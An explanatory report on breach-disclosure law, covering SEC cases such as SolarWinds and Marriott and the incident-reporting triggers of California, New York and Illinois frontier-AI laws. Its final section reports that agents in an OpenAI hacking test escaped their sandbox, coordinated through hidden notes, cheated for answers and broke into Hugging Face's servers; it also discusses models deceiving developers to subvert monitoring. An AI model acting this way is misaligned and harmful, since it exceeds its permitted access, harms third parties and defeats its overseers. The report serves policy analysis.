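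A reporting deadline that starts with the company's own determination works badly here, because the people who make that determination lack the facts. At Unisys and Blackbaud, they may have sincerely believed there was nothing to decide. If the deadline had started when any member of the security staff discovered the theft, both companies would have been late within days, and they would have had a strong reason to fix their internal reporting beforehand. But under such a rule, one technician's suspicion could commit the company to a deadline.

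The SEC has enforced a rule of roughly that kind against Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. In April 2021 the company learned that an intruder might have exploited a flaw in its remote-access system. Stock exchanges must tell the SEC about intrusions immediately, but the company's staff took several days to inform the legal and compliance officials at its subsidiaries. The staff had meanwhile concluded that the effect was trivial. The company still paid a $10 million penalty in 2024. Jenner & Block cite the penalty as a sign that the SEC presumes in favour of disclosure even while a company is still investigating. The case also shows that regulators can enforce a discovery-based rule without proving harm, which helps explain why companies dislike such rules.

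### What SolarWinds missed

Hackers had been in SolarWinds' network since January 2019, but the company was mostly unaware of it until Saturday 12 December 2020, when the security firm FireEye called its chief executive about the malicious code. FireEye had found the code while investigating its own breach. SolarWinds filed a public report on Monday 14 December, and no disclosure rule in force today would have required one sooner.

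SolarWinds had received two earlier warnings, though. In mid-2020, a branch of the US Justice Department that was trying out Orion noticed the program contacting an unknown website. In October, the security firm Palo Alto Networks reported suspicious activity involving its own copy of Orion. SolarWinds investigated both reports but did not find the cause of either. At least one employee noticed that the two reports were similar. According to the SEC's complaint, he told Palo Alto Networks that the company had not seen anything similar, then wrote "Well I just lied" to a colleague.

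A reporting rule that covers incidents that "may have" occurred, like the Defense Department's, could have helped at this point. Two short confidential reports about the same program, about four months apart, might have led an agency to ask SolarWinds harder questions in October, which would have given Orion's users up to two months' more warning. This is far from certain, because the first report came from a government department and nobody in government connected it with the second in time. But of the six cases, SolarWinds is the strongest argument for collecting early reports in one place, because each victim had only a small part of the evidence.

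### An intruder who came with the company

According to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an attacker placed a hidden control program on a computer belonging to the hotel group Starwood on 29 July 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in September 2016 and kept its reservation system running separately. The attacker remained in that system for almost two more years.

Before the sale, Starwood had found a different break-in, which exposed payment card details. It told customers in November 2015, four days after it and Marriott announced their merger. Neither Starwood's investigation of that breach nor Marriott's checks before the purchase uncovered the other intruder, so dealing with one breach may leave a company overconfident about its security.

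Marriott learned on 8 September 2018 that a monitoring tool had flagged an unusual database query. On 17 September, investigators found a program that let an outsider control a computer remotely. They told the FBI on 29 October. On 13 November they found two encrypted files that the attacker had deleted, and on 19 November they opened one and found guests' records. Marriott announced the breach on 30 November and at first estimated that it affected up to 500 million guests. Its chief executive gave most of these dates to a US Senate committee in 2019.

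Of the 1,585 days between the break-in and the announcement, 1,502 passed before anyone at Marriott or Starwood suspected anything. Even a rule requiring disclosure on the day of discovery would have removed only the last 5% of the delay. A four-business-day deadline counted from 19 November would have fallen on Monday 26 November, four days before Marriott disclosed the breach. A reasonable-belief rule would have applied earlier, since the remote-control program was good evidence of an intrusion by 17 September. A confidential report three days later would have come 71 days before the public announcement.

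European data protection law already required companies to report personal data breaches within 72 hours. Marriott argued that the 72 hours should start only once a company was reasonably certain that someone had compromised personal data. The ICO rejected that reading but did not penalise Marriott for late notification. It fined the company £18.4 million in 2020 for inadequate security. That was probably the right focus, because better monitoring could have revealed the breach years earlier, while a better deadline could have brought the notification forward by only weeks.

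### How long intruders go unnoticed

It is exceptional for an intrusion to go undetected for four years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates breaches for clients, puts the median time between an attacker's entry and first detection at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network devices, stayed for nearly 400 days.

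Mandiant attributes much of the increase to intruders who stay in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers and remote-access gateways, which ordinary security tools often do not monitor. Evidence is also lost during long intrusions. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so when they find an intruder after 400 days, they have no record of roughly the first 310. They may then be unable to establish how the intruder got in or what was taken, and without knowing what was taken, they will struggle to judge whether the theft was material.

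Companies are getting better at finding intruders themselves. Victims first found the evidence internally in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. Almost half still learned of the intrusion from someone else, as SolarWinds had.

These figures probably understate the delay that matters for reporting. They measure only the time to first detection, not the time a company then needs to understand the breach, which was 72 days at Marriott. They also cover only organisations that called in Mandiant, and exclude intrusions that nobody has noticed. The median combines espionage with ransomware attacks, so 122 days is a better guide than 14 for a theft of secrets.

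A minor alert can also become a serious one quickly. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to another group, which does the damage. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher advises companies to treat low-level alerts as signs of a coming attack. Leaving minor alerts for a weekly review and escalating only the serious ones therefore looks risky.

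The figures mostly describe human attackers. Mandiant saw malicious programs that queried language models while running, and one that searched victims' machines for AI tools it could use. But Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became a direct result of AI.

### Microsoft and F5 under the new rule

The hackers behind the SolarWinds compromise got into Microsoft in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account. They then read the email of senior executives and of employees in the security and legal departments. Microsoft detected them on Friday 12 January 2024 and filed under Item 1.05 the following Friday. Monday was a public holiday, so the filing would have met a four-business-day deadline even if that deadline had run from discovery.

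When Microsoft first reported the intrusion, it did not know how far the hackers had gone. On 8 March, 49 days later, it amended the report to disclose that they had been using passwords and other secrets found in the emails to try to get further in, and had reached some of its source code and internal systems. Their password-guessing had increased as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft still had not determined that the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. In April, CISA revealed that the hackers had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies.

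A reporting system should handle late knowledge this way, and a different trigger would not have worked better. But Microsoft's two filings went beyond what the rule required. In May 2024, SEC staff encouraged companies that had not yet decided whether an incident was material to disclose it under Item 8.01. Until it made that decision, a company in Microsoft's position today would probably report and update under that item voluntarily, if at all.

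Microsoft was slower to correct itself after a different intrusion. In September 2023 it published a blog post explaining how Chinese hackers had obtained a key to its email service. It later concluded that it had no evidence for part of that explanation but did not amend the post until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the intrusion, criticised the delay. The amendment duty in Item 1.05 did not apply because the post was not a securities filing.

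F5's case is unusual because the government approved its delay in disclosing the breach. The company makes BIG-IP products, which manage traffic to many large organisations' websites and applications. On 9 August 2025 it learned that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into its systems. They had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or made public. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been inside for at least a year.

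On 12 September, 34 days after F5 discovered the breach, the Justice Department decided that the company could postpone disclosure. F5 filed on 15 October, but the filing did not include the date when F5 judged the incident material. If F5 used one full 30-day postponement, its original deadline was 15 September, and it would have judged the incident material on about 9 September, a month after discovery.

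For 67 days, F5's customers relied on products whose weaknesses a hostile government had been studying. Earlier disclosure might have made things worse by alerting other attackers to unfixed flaws. F5 released a large set of fixes on the day it disclosed, and CISA immediately ordered federal agencies to install them. F5's failure, if it failed at all, was taking so long to detect the hackers, which no reporting trigger addresses. A trigger based on discovery might have shortened the month before the Justice Department's decision, but the government could presumably have postponed disclosure under that rule too.

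### Hindsight in the SolarWinds case

The early signs of a breach look obvious once everybody knows how it ended. SolarWinds' two warnings from 2020 seem alarming now, but to the staff who received them they were unexplained reports about a product with some 33,000 customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023, and the case became the main test of how far a regulator can judge decisions about such warnings in hindsight.

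Part of the lawsuit concerned the filing of 14 December 2020, in which SolarWinds wrote that it was still investigating whether attackers had successfully exploited the weakness in Orion. The SEC argued that this was misleading because the company already knew of exploitation at FireEye and had the two earlier reports. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed this claim on 18 July 2024. He read the filing as a whole and considered its timing, two days after the call from FireEye and early in the investigation. SolarWinds had admitted that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the malicious code, and its shares fell by about a quarter in two days, so investors had evidently understood that the news was bad. Engelmayer wrote that the SEC's claims about the company's statements after the attack "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation".

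The judge also dismissed the claim that SolarWinds had inadequate procedures for informing its senior managers. The company graded incidents by severity and reported the serious ones to those managers. The SEC alleged that staff had graded the two warnings too low, so the managers never saw them. The judge held that two wrong grades did not show that the grading system was defective. This part of the ruling matters most for intrusions understood late, because it protects a company whose staff honestly misjudge severity under a reasonable system. It would not obviously have protected Unisys, where the SEC found fault with the system itself.

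The judge let the SEC continue with one group of fraud claims, about a statement on SolarWinds' website that allegedly made its password and access controls sound much better than they were. Those claims did not depend on hindsight, because the SEC cited internal messages from the same period that contradicted the statement.

On 2 July 2025 the parties told the judge that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped the whole case before trial. In return, the defendants promised only not to pursue claims against the government over the litigation. The SEC wrote in its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

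The 2024 ruling therefore stands, but it is one trial judge's decision on whether the SEC's allegations were sufficient, and other judges do not have to follow it. The dismissal may have more practical effect, because a company deciding whether to disclose an intrusion it only partly understands now has less reason to fear an SEC lawsuit than it had in 2023.

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had made a similar complaint when they dissented from the four settlements of October 2024. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* describes how they accused their colleagues of regulating through enforcement and relying on immaterial details. Their criticism is fair in Check Point's case. The charge of hindsight fits Avaya and Mimecast less well, because the SEC relied on facts that both companies knew when they wrote their disclosures. It is fair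 to ask whether Avaya's 145 files were material to investors, but the answer did not depend on anything Avaya learned later.

### Whether leniency rewards slow investigation

If regulators judge companies only by what they knew at the time, a company can protect itself by not finding out. Suppose an intruder copies the customer databases of two listed companies, and both notice the same strange login. One hires investigators, discovers the theft within ten days and files a report, and its share price falls. The other gives the job to an overworked administrator, who closes the ticket. That company never learns of the theft, so it never has to file, and once its logs expire after 90 days, nobody can prove what a better investigation would have found.

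The SEC's requirement to decide "without unreasonable delay" is meant to prevent this, but it is easier to enforce when a company postpones the meeting to decide than when it asks too few questions. Yahoo is an exception because the SEC was able to penalize it. The company had strong evidence of a vast theft and did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers, whose job would have been to ask whether it had to disclose. Wccftech's *Yahoo (Altaba) Finally Charged with “Failing to Disclose Massive Cybersecurity Breach”* quotes Steven Peikin, co-director of the SEC's enforcement division, as saying when the penalty was announced that "we do not second-guess good faith exercises of judgment about cyber-incident disclosure", but that a response could be so inadequate that the SEC had to act.

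Companies can also gain by coming forward early. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* warns companies against waiting to finish an investigation before contacting the SEC. The SEC values prompt notice of incidents that are likely to be material, and a company is less likely to get credit for cooperating if the SEC first hears of the breach from somebody else. But the firm also warns that reporting an incident that proves immaterial can bring expense, disruption and unwanted questions about the company's controls, and a cautious lawyer could decide to wait for that reason.

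None of the six companies is known to have investigated slowly on purpose, but deliberate delay would be hard to tell from incompetence, and the companies most skilled at delaying would not appear in this table. Concern about deliberate delay still seems justified because companies have an incentive to investigate slowly, and penalties have become less likely since the SolarWinds dismissal.

A regulator can punish neglect without punishing honest mistakes by judging each decision on what the company knew at the time and what a competent investigation would have found. Yahoo easily fails that test. Marriott does fairly well for the weeks after September 2018 but badly for the two years before, when it was running a system it had not properly checked. SolarWinds is harder to judge, because its staff investigated both warnings and found nothing, but a stronger team might have found the malicious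 code in June. To apply the test, a regulator needs to know what the company saw and when, so the company must have kept its logs and a dated note of each decision, neither of which Item 1.05 requires.

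## What state frontier-model laws require developers to report

Unlike Item 1.05, the laws passed by California, New York and Illinois cover privately held developers as well as publicly traded ones, and they address harm to the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws define a reportable incident in almost identical words, so a developer with nothing to report in California will usually have nothing to report in the other two.

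### Who has to report

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to.

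The duty covers only incidents involving the developer's frontier models. If one of its smaller models breaks into a bank's network, California and Illinois encourage but do not require a report. The California Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of covered models and developers every year. That seems wise, since better training methods may produce a dangerous model below the computing threshold. But the review does not cover the definition of a reportable incident.

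### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

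Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable by itself, regardless of the model's value or who stole them. If someone is hurt, the injury does not have to be serious to count as "bodily injury", so one broken arm would be enough.

The same Act defines weight theft more broadly in its chapter on whistleblowers. That definition also includes theft that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property", and it covers all foundation models, not just those above the computing threshold. But the chapter uses the definition only to identify the employees it protects, whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. If someone used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the developer would have to respect those employees' rights, but it would not have to report the theft unless the losses also met the catastrophic-risk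 test. The Legislature did not explain the difference, which may be a drafting accident.

Under SB 53, an escape like that of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face counts as a loss-of-control incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law does not define "loss of control", but the escape fits the ordinary sense of the phrase.

The deception category is also limited to models that deceive their own developer, so tricking another company's staff or escaping through an unmonitored gap is not enough. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so a model that unexpectedly tampered with its monitoring during a coding test could still fall into the category.

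The last condition is the hardest, because the developer must judge whether the deception shows a materially greater risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Two competent teams could read the same logs and disagree, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to prefer the milder reading. Successful deception is also hard to notice, so the developer may find the evidence only when it reviews old logs.

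### Why an attack directed by people may not count

The definition of catastrophic risk does most of the work in deciding which cyberattacks are reportable. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

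- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a developer's hosted model to attack hospitals. The gang picks the targets, reads what the model finds and approves each step, and 60 patients die in one attack. Read literally, the cyberattack wording does not cover this attack because humans supervised it, even though the supervisors were the attackers. The weight-theft category does not apply because the gang used an ordinary account, and the loss-of-control category does not apply because the model did what its user wanted. The developer could therefore have no duty to report the attack,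 even if it found the gang's instructions in its own logs.

A regulator could dispute this reading because SB 53 does not specify whose oversight matters, and an attacker who types one instruction and leaves an agent to work for three days barely supervises it. That argument is strong for a mostly automated attack but weak for one in which people make the main decisions. A regulator might also argue that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards has evaded its developer's control, though it is more natural to say that the user did.

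The scale requirement is also unclear. If an unsupervised agent attacks a water company and twelve people become seriously ill, a catastrophic risk has probably not materialised, because the definition describes a disaster involving more than 50 people. One could argue that the risk materialised when the attack began and that the illnesses are harm resulting from it, but this is a strained reading of the text.

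The meaning of "single incident" is also unclear. An agent that steals $2 million from each of 600 companies does $1.2 billion in damage, but the thefts may not count as one incident, because SB 53 has no equivalent of "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" in the SEC's definition. Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets could count towards the total, but a fall in a company's share price could not, even though investors might care about it most.

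The definition also excludes harm done by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Attackers nearly always use other software, so a developer could spend a long time just deciding whether its model materially contributed.

The table applies the most natural reading to some invented cases.

| What happens | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| A gang directs a hosted model in an attack on a hospital, and 60 patients die | Probably not |
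| An unsupervised agent attacks a hospital, and 60 patients die | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent attacks a hospital, and three patients die | Only if someone had lost control of the agent |
| An agent escapes and copies another company's files, and nobody is hurt | Only if the damage exceeds $1 billion, or the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |
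| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is known to be hurt | No |

### California's deadlines and what happens to a report

A developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". A California State Assembly committee analysis described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. The enacted wording is more lenient because the 15 days don't start until the developer discovers the incident.

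SB 53 does not define discovery. It also has no equivalent of the SEC's requirement that a company decide "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident is material, so a developer that discovers a theft has no express duty under the reporting provision to investigate where the stolen copy went or what it did.

Under SB 53, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and the theft of model weights does not count as one until somebody is hurt. A developer that learned a thief was about to use its model to attack a power station would therefore have no 24-hour duty until after the first injury. The duty can apply earlier for a deceptive model, because that category of incident requires no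 injury.

A report under SB 53 gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. If the developer learns more afterwards, it "may" file an amended report, but unlike Item 1.05, SB 53 doesn't require one, even if the first report badly understated an attack.

Members of the public can also submit reports through the same portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. This is unfortunate because a victim may know of harm that the developer cannot see.

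The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office or the Attorney General may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not require anyone to warn likely victims.

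From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and aggregated. According to CalMatters (2025), the summary might show how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not which models are responsible. The narrow triggers could make it even less informative. The office cannot aggregate a single incident, and if it has reviewed none, readers will not know whether there were no serious events or whether those that occurred fell outside the definition.

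Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous agent before it does harm. But they describe what the developer thinks might happen, and SB 53 does not require them to list thefts or escapes.

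A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. For a developer that barely qualifies as large, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The same maximum applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer could therefore make early reporting enforceable against itself by promising in its framework to report every theft of weights, though it does not have to.

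### Weights stolen in March, an injury linked to them in September

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a developer's unreleased model on 9 March 2027. The developer notices on 16 March, fixes the vulnerability and calls the FBI, but cannot tell what happens to the copy. On 24 August an attack on a chemical plant's control system leaves a worker with burns. On 7 September the plant's investigators send the developer code the attackers left behind, and its engineers think it looks like the stolen model's output. On 20 September their tests confirm that the model wrote it.

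The developer discovers the theft on 16 March, but it is not yet a critical safety incident because it has not hurt anybody. It becomes a reportable incident on 24 August, 168 days after the theft, when the worker is burned. Nobody knows this at the time, because the developer doesn't know about the injury and the plant doesn't know about the theft.

The developer most plausibly discovers the incident on 20 September, when it knows of the theft, the injury and the connection between them. Its report to California is due 15 days later, on 5 October. A stricter official might put discovery at 7 September, when the connection became likely, and expect the report by 22 September. Discovery cannot date from 16 March, even if the theft is treated as the underlying event, because the deadline would then have been 31 March, nearly five months before there was an incident to report.

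In New York and Illinois, where reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period, the report would probably be due on 10 September. That is 25 days earlier than in California, which would help if the thief is planning another attack, but still 185 days after the theft and 17 days after the injury.

Small changes to the facts can remove the duty or put it in doubt. If the attackers leave no trace of the model, nobody connects the injury to the theft. If the plant loses $40 million but no worker is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. If the worker is injured a week later by a valve the attack weakened, the developer can dispute whether the theft "results in" the injury. The date to put on the form is also uncertain, since the "date of the critical safety incident" could be 9 March or 24 August.

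If the laws had covered the theft itself, California's report would have been due on 31 March and New York's on 19 March. The authorities would then have known that someone had stolen a capable model, and they could have looked for signs of it in attacks over the summer. An earlier report might still not have saved the worker, because the authorities could not have known in March that the thief would choose this plant.

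### New York counts from reasonable belief

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took two rounds of legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025 after a standoff with legislators, on the understanding that they would rewrite most of it the following year to match California's language. Her proposal had given developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and a requirement to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened.

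The rewrite is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* page. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California's deadline instead runs from discovery.

Because of the word "or", a developer might claim that it can choose between the two starting points and wait for its own determination. The better reading is that the earlier one governs. Reasonable belief nearly always comes before a determination, so including it would add nothing if developers could wait for the later point.

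Reasonable belief here also depends on the facts the developer has learned, even if no one has yet drawn the conclusion, so managers could not postpone the reporting deadline by putting off a meeting. It is less clear whether the developer has "learned" something that only one engineer knows, which was the problem at Unisys and Blackbaud.

New York's standard improves on California's mainly for incidents that have already hurt someone. The developer must reasonably believe that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, and for stolen weights the definition still requires a death or injury. A developer that is certain of the theft and fears that it will lead to deaths or injuries therefore has nothing to report yet. In that respect the rule is much weaker than CISA's proposed rule, which applies a similar belief standard to the cyber incident itself.

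New York may be able to fix this without another statute. The New York State Senate's text creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to administer the law. That office can adopt rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. It could perhaps require a separate report of any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer would probably object that the legislature had already decided which thefts to include. That objection has some merit, but the power is broadly worded, and California's emergency office has no similar power.

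As under California's law, developers may amend their reports but do not have to, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The 24-hour rule has the same limitation as California's. Starting in 2028, the office must produce a yearly summary, including any changes to the law it recommends.

### Illinois adds a second recipient and an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The act copies the four kinds of critical safety incident and starts the reporting period only when a developer reasonably believes one has occurred, which avoids the ambiguous "or" in New York's law. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

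| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
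| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First state summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor. Each year from 2028, the auditor will check whether the developer has followed its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The auditor will have access to the materials reasonably needed for this, so it might see how the developer handled a theft or an escape that the developer decided not to report. But the Act does not direct the auditor to look for missing incident reports, and none of the three laws gives state officials a regular way to check a decision not to report.

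### Why legislators set the threshold so high

The laws mainly address disasters. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also wrote that intervention should balance AI's benefits against "material risks". The California State Assembly analysis described incident reporting as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, similarly speaks of both AI's promise in curing disease and advancing research and a responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks that come with it, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

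Politics also mattered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened the expert group whose report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the Legislature's "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. New York's governor also pushed that state's law towards California's narrower language. A bill with broad triggers might never have become law.

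These are reasonable grounds for limiting the laws to large models and severe risks, but they do not explain why a theft of weights must injure someone before it has to be reported. California's findings also give no reason for the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and they support earlier reporting. In them, the legislature names AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as dangers and calls timely reporting essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If officials hear of a stolen model only after it has injured someone, they have not learned of the risk while it was emerging.

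Part of the problem may be that the laws use "catastrophic risk" both to define what a large developer's safety framework must plan for and to determine which events developers must report. A high threshold makes sense for the framework, because planning for every small harm would be expensive and distracting. Reporting takes less work, since a report is a few plain sentences and large developers must already maintain a process for identifying critical safety incidents. A lower threshold would add some work in sorting out doubtful cases, but a duty to report the theft of a frontier model's weights would probably add very little.

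### Federal attempts to override the state laws

No federal statute overrides these laws as of early December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, but it does not itself cancel any state law.

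Progress since then has been slow. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were onerous had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state laws are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI also sued over a Colorado AI law, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

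Federal pressure has affected pending bills more than enacted laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

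A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. It used the familiar figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower but directly targets the state reporting laws. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting.

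The industry's case for a single rule is partly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is fair for AI laws in general but weaker for these three, which share a definition of what to report and apply only to companies that can afford to train a frontier model. A developer with an incident in all three states would have to meet two different deadlines and write to four offices, which is a small nuisance.

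California and New York may designate federal reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and Illinois must do so. A developer that meets a designated standard then satisfies that state's reporting duty. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

Trahan moved towards this position on 19 November, when she released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. If the final bill required developers to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt, the states' reporting triggers would be weaker and would be overridden. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which improves the revised bill's chances, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame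 and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

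## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face a little over six months after SB 53 took effect. No human directed the intrusion, and OpenAI learned only a week after it ended that its agents were responsible. The intrusion was the first real test of the law's reporting duty, and California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report.

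### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use with its safeguards on.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They could install software through an internal service, and they found previously unknown flaws in that service that let them reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other notes and share what they had found. Once online, they collected Hugging Face users' login details that were already publicly exposed, then exploited further flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

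The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

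The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

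### What each company knew

The table combines the two companies' accounts. Hugging Face has not given the exact day on which it detected the intrusion, only the week.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes, then reached the internet | In late May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Nothing, as far as is known |
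| 26 and 27 June | Agents took administrator control of the internal software service | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue | Nothing, as far as is known |
| 4 to 7 July | The service crashed under the agents' activity | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, closed the routes they knew of and restarted testing | Nothing, as far as is known |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the break-in | It detected an intruder in the week of 13 July |
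| 16 July | Hugging Face published its notice | It could read the notice | An autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe | There had been a breach at a supplier | No change |
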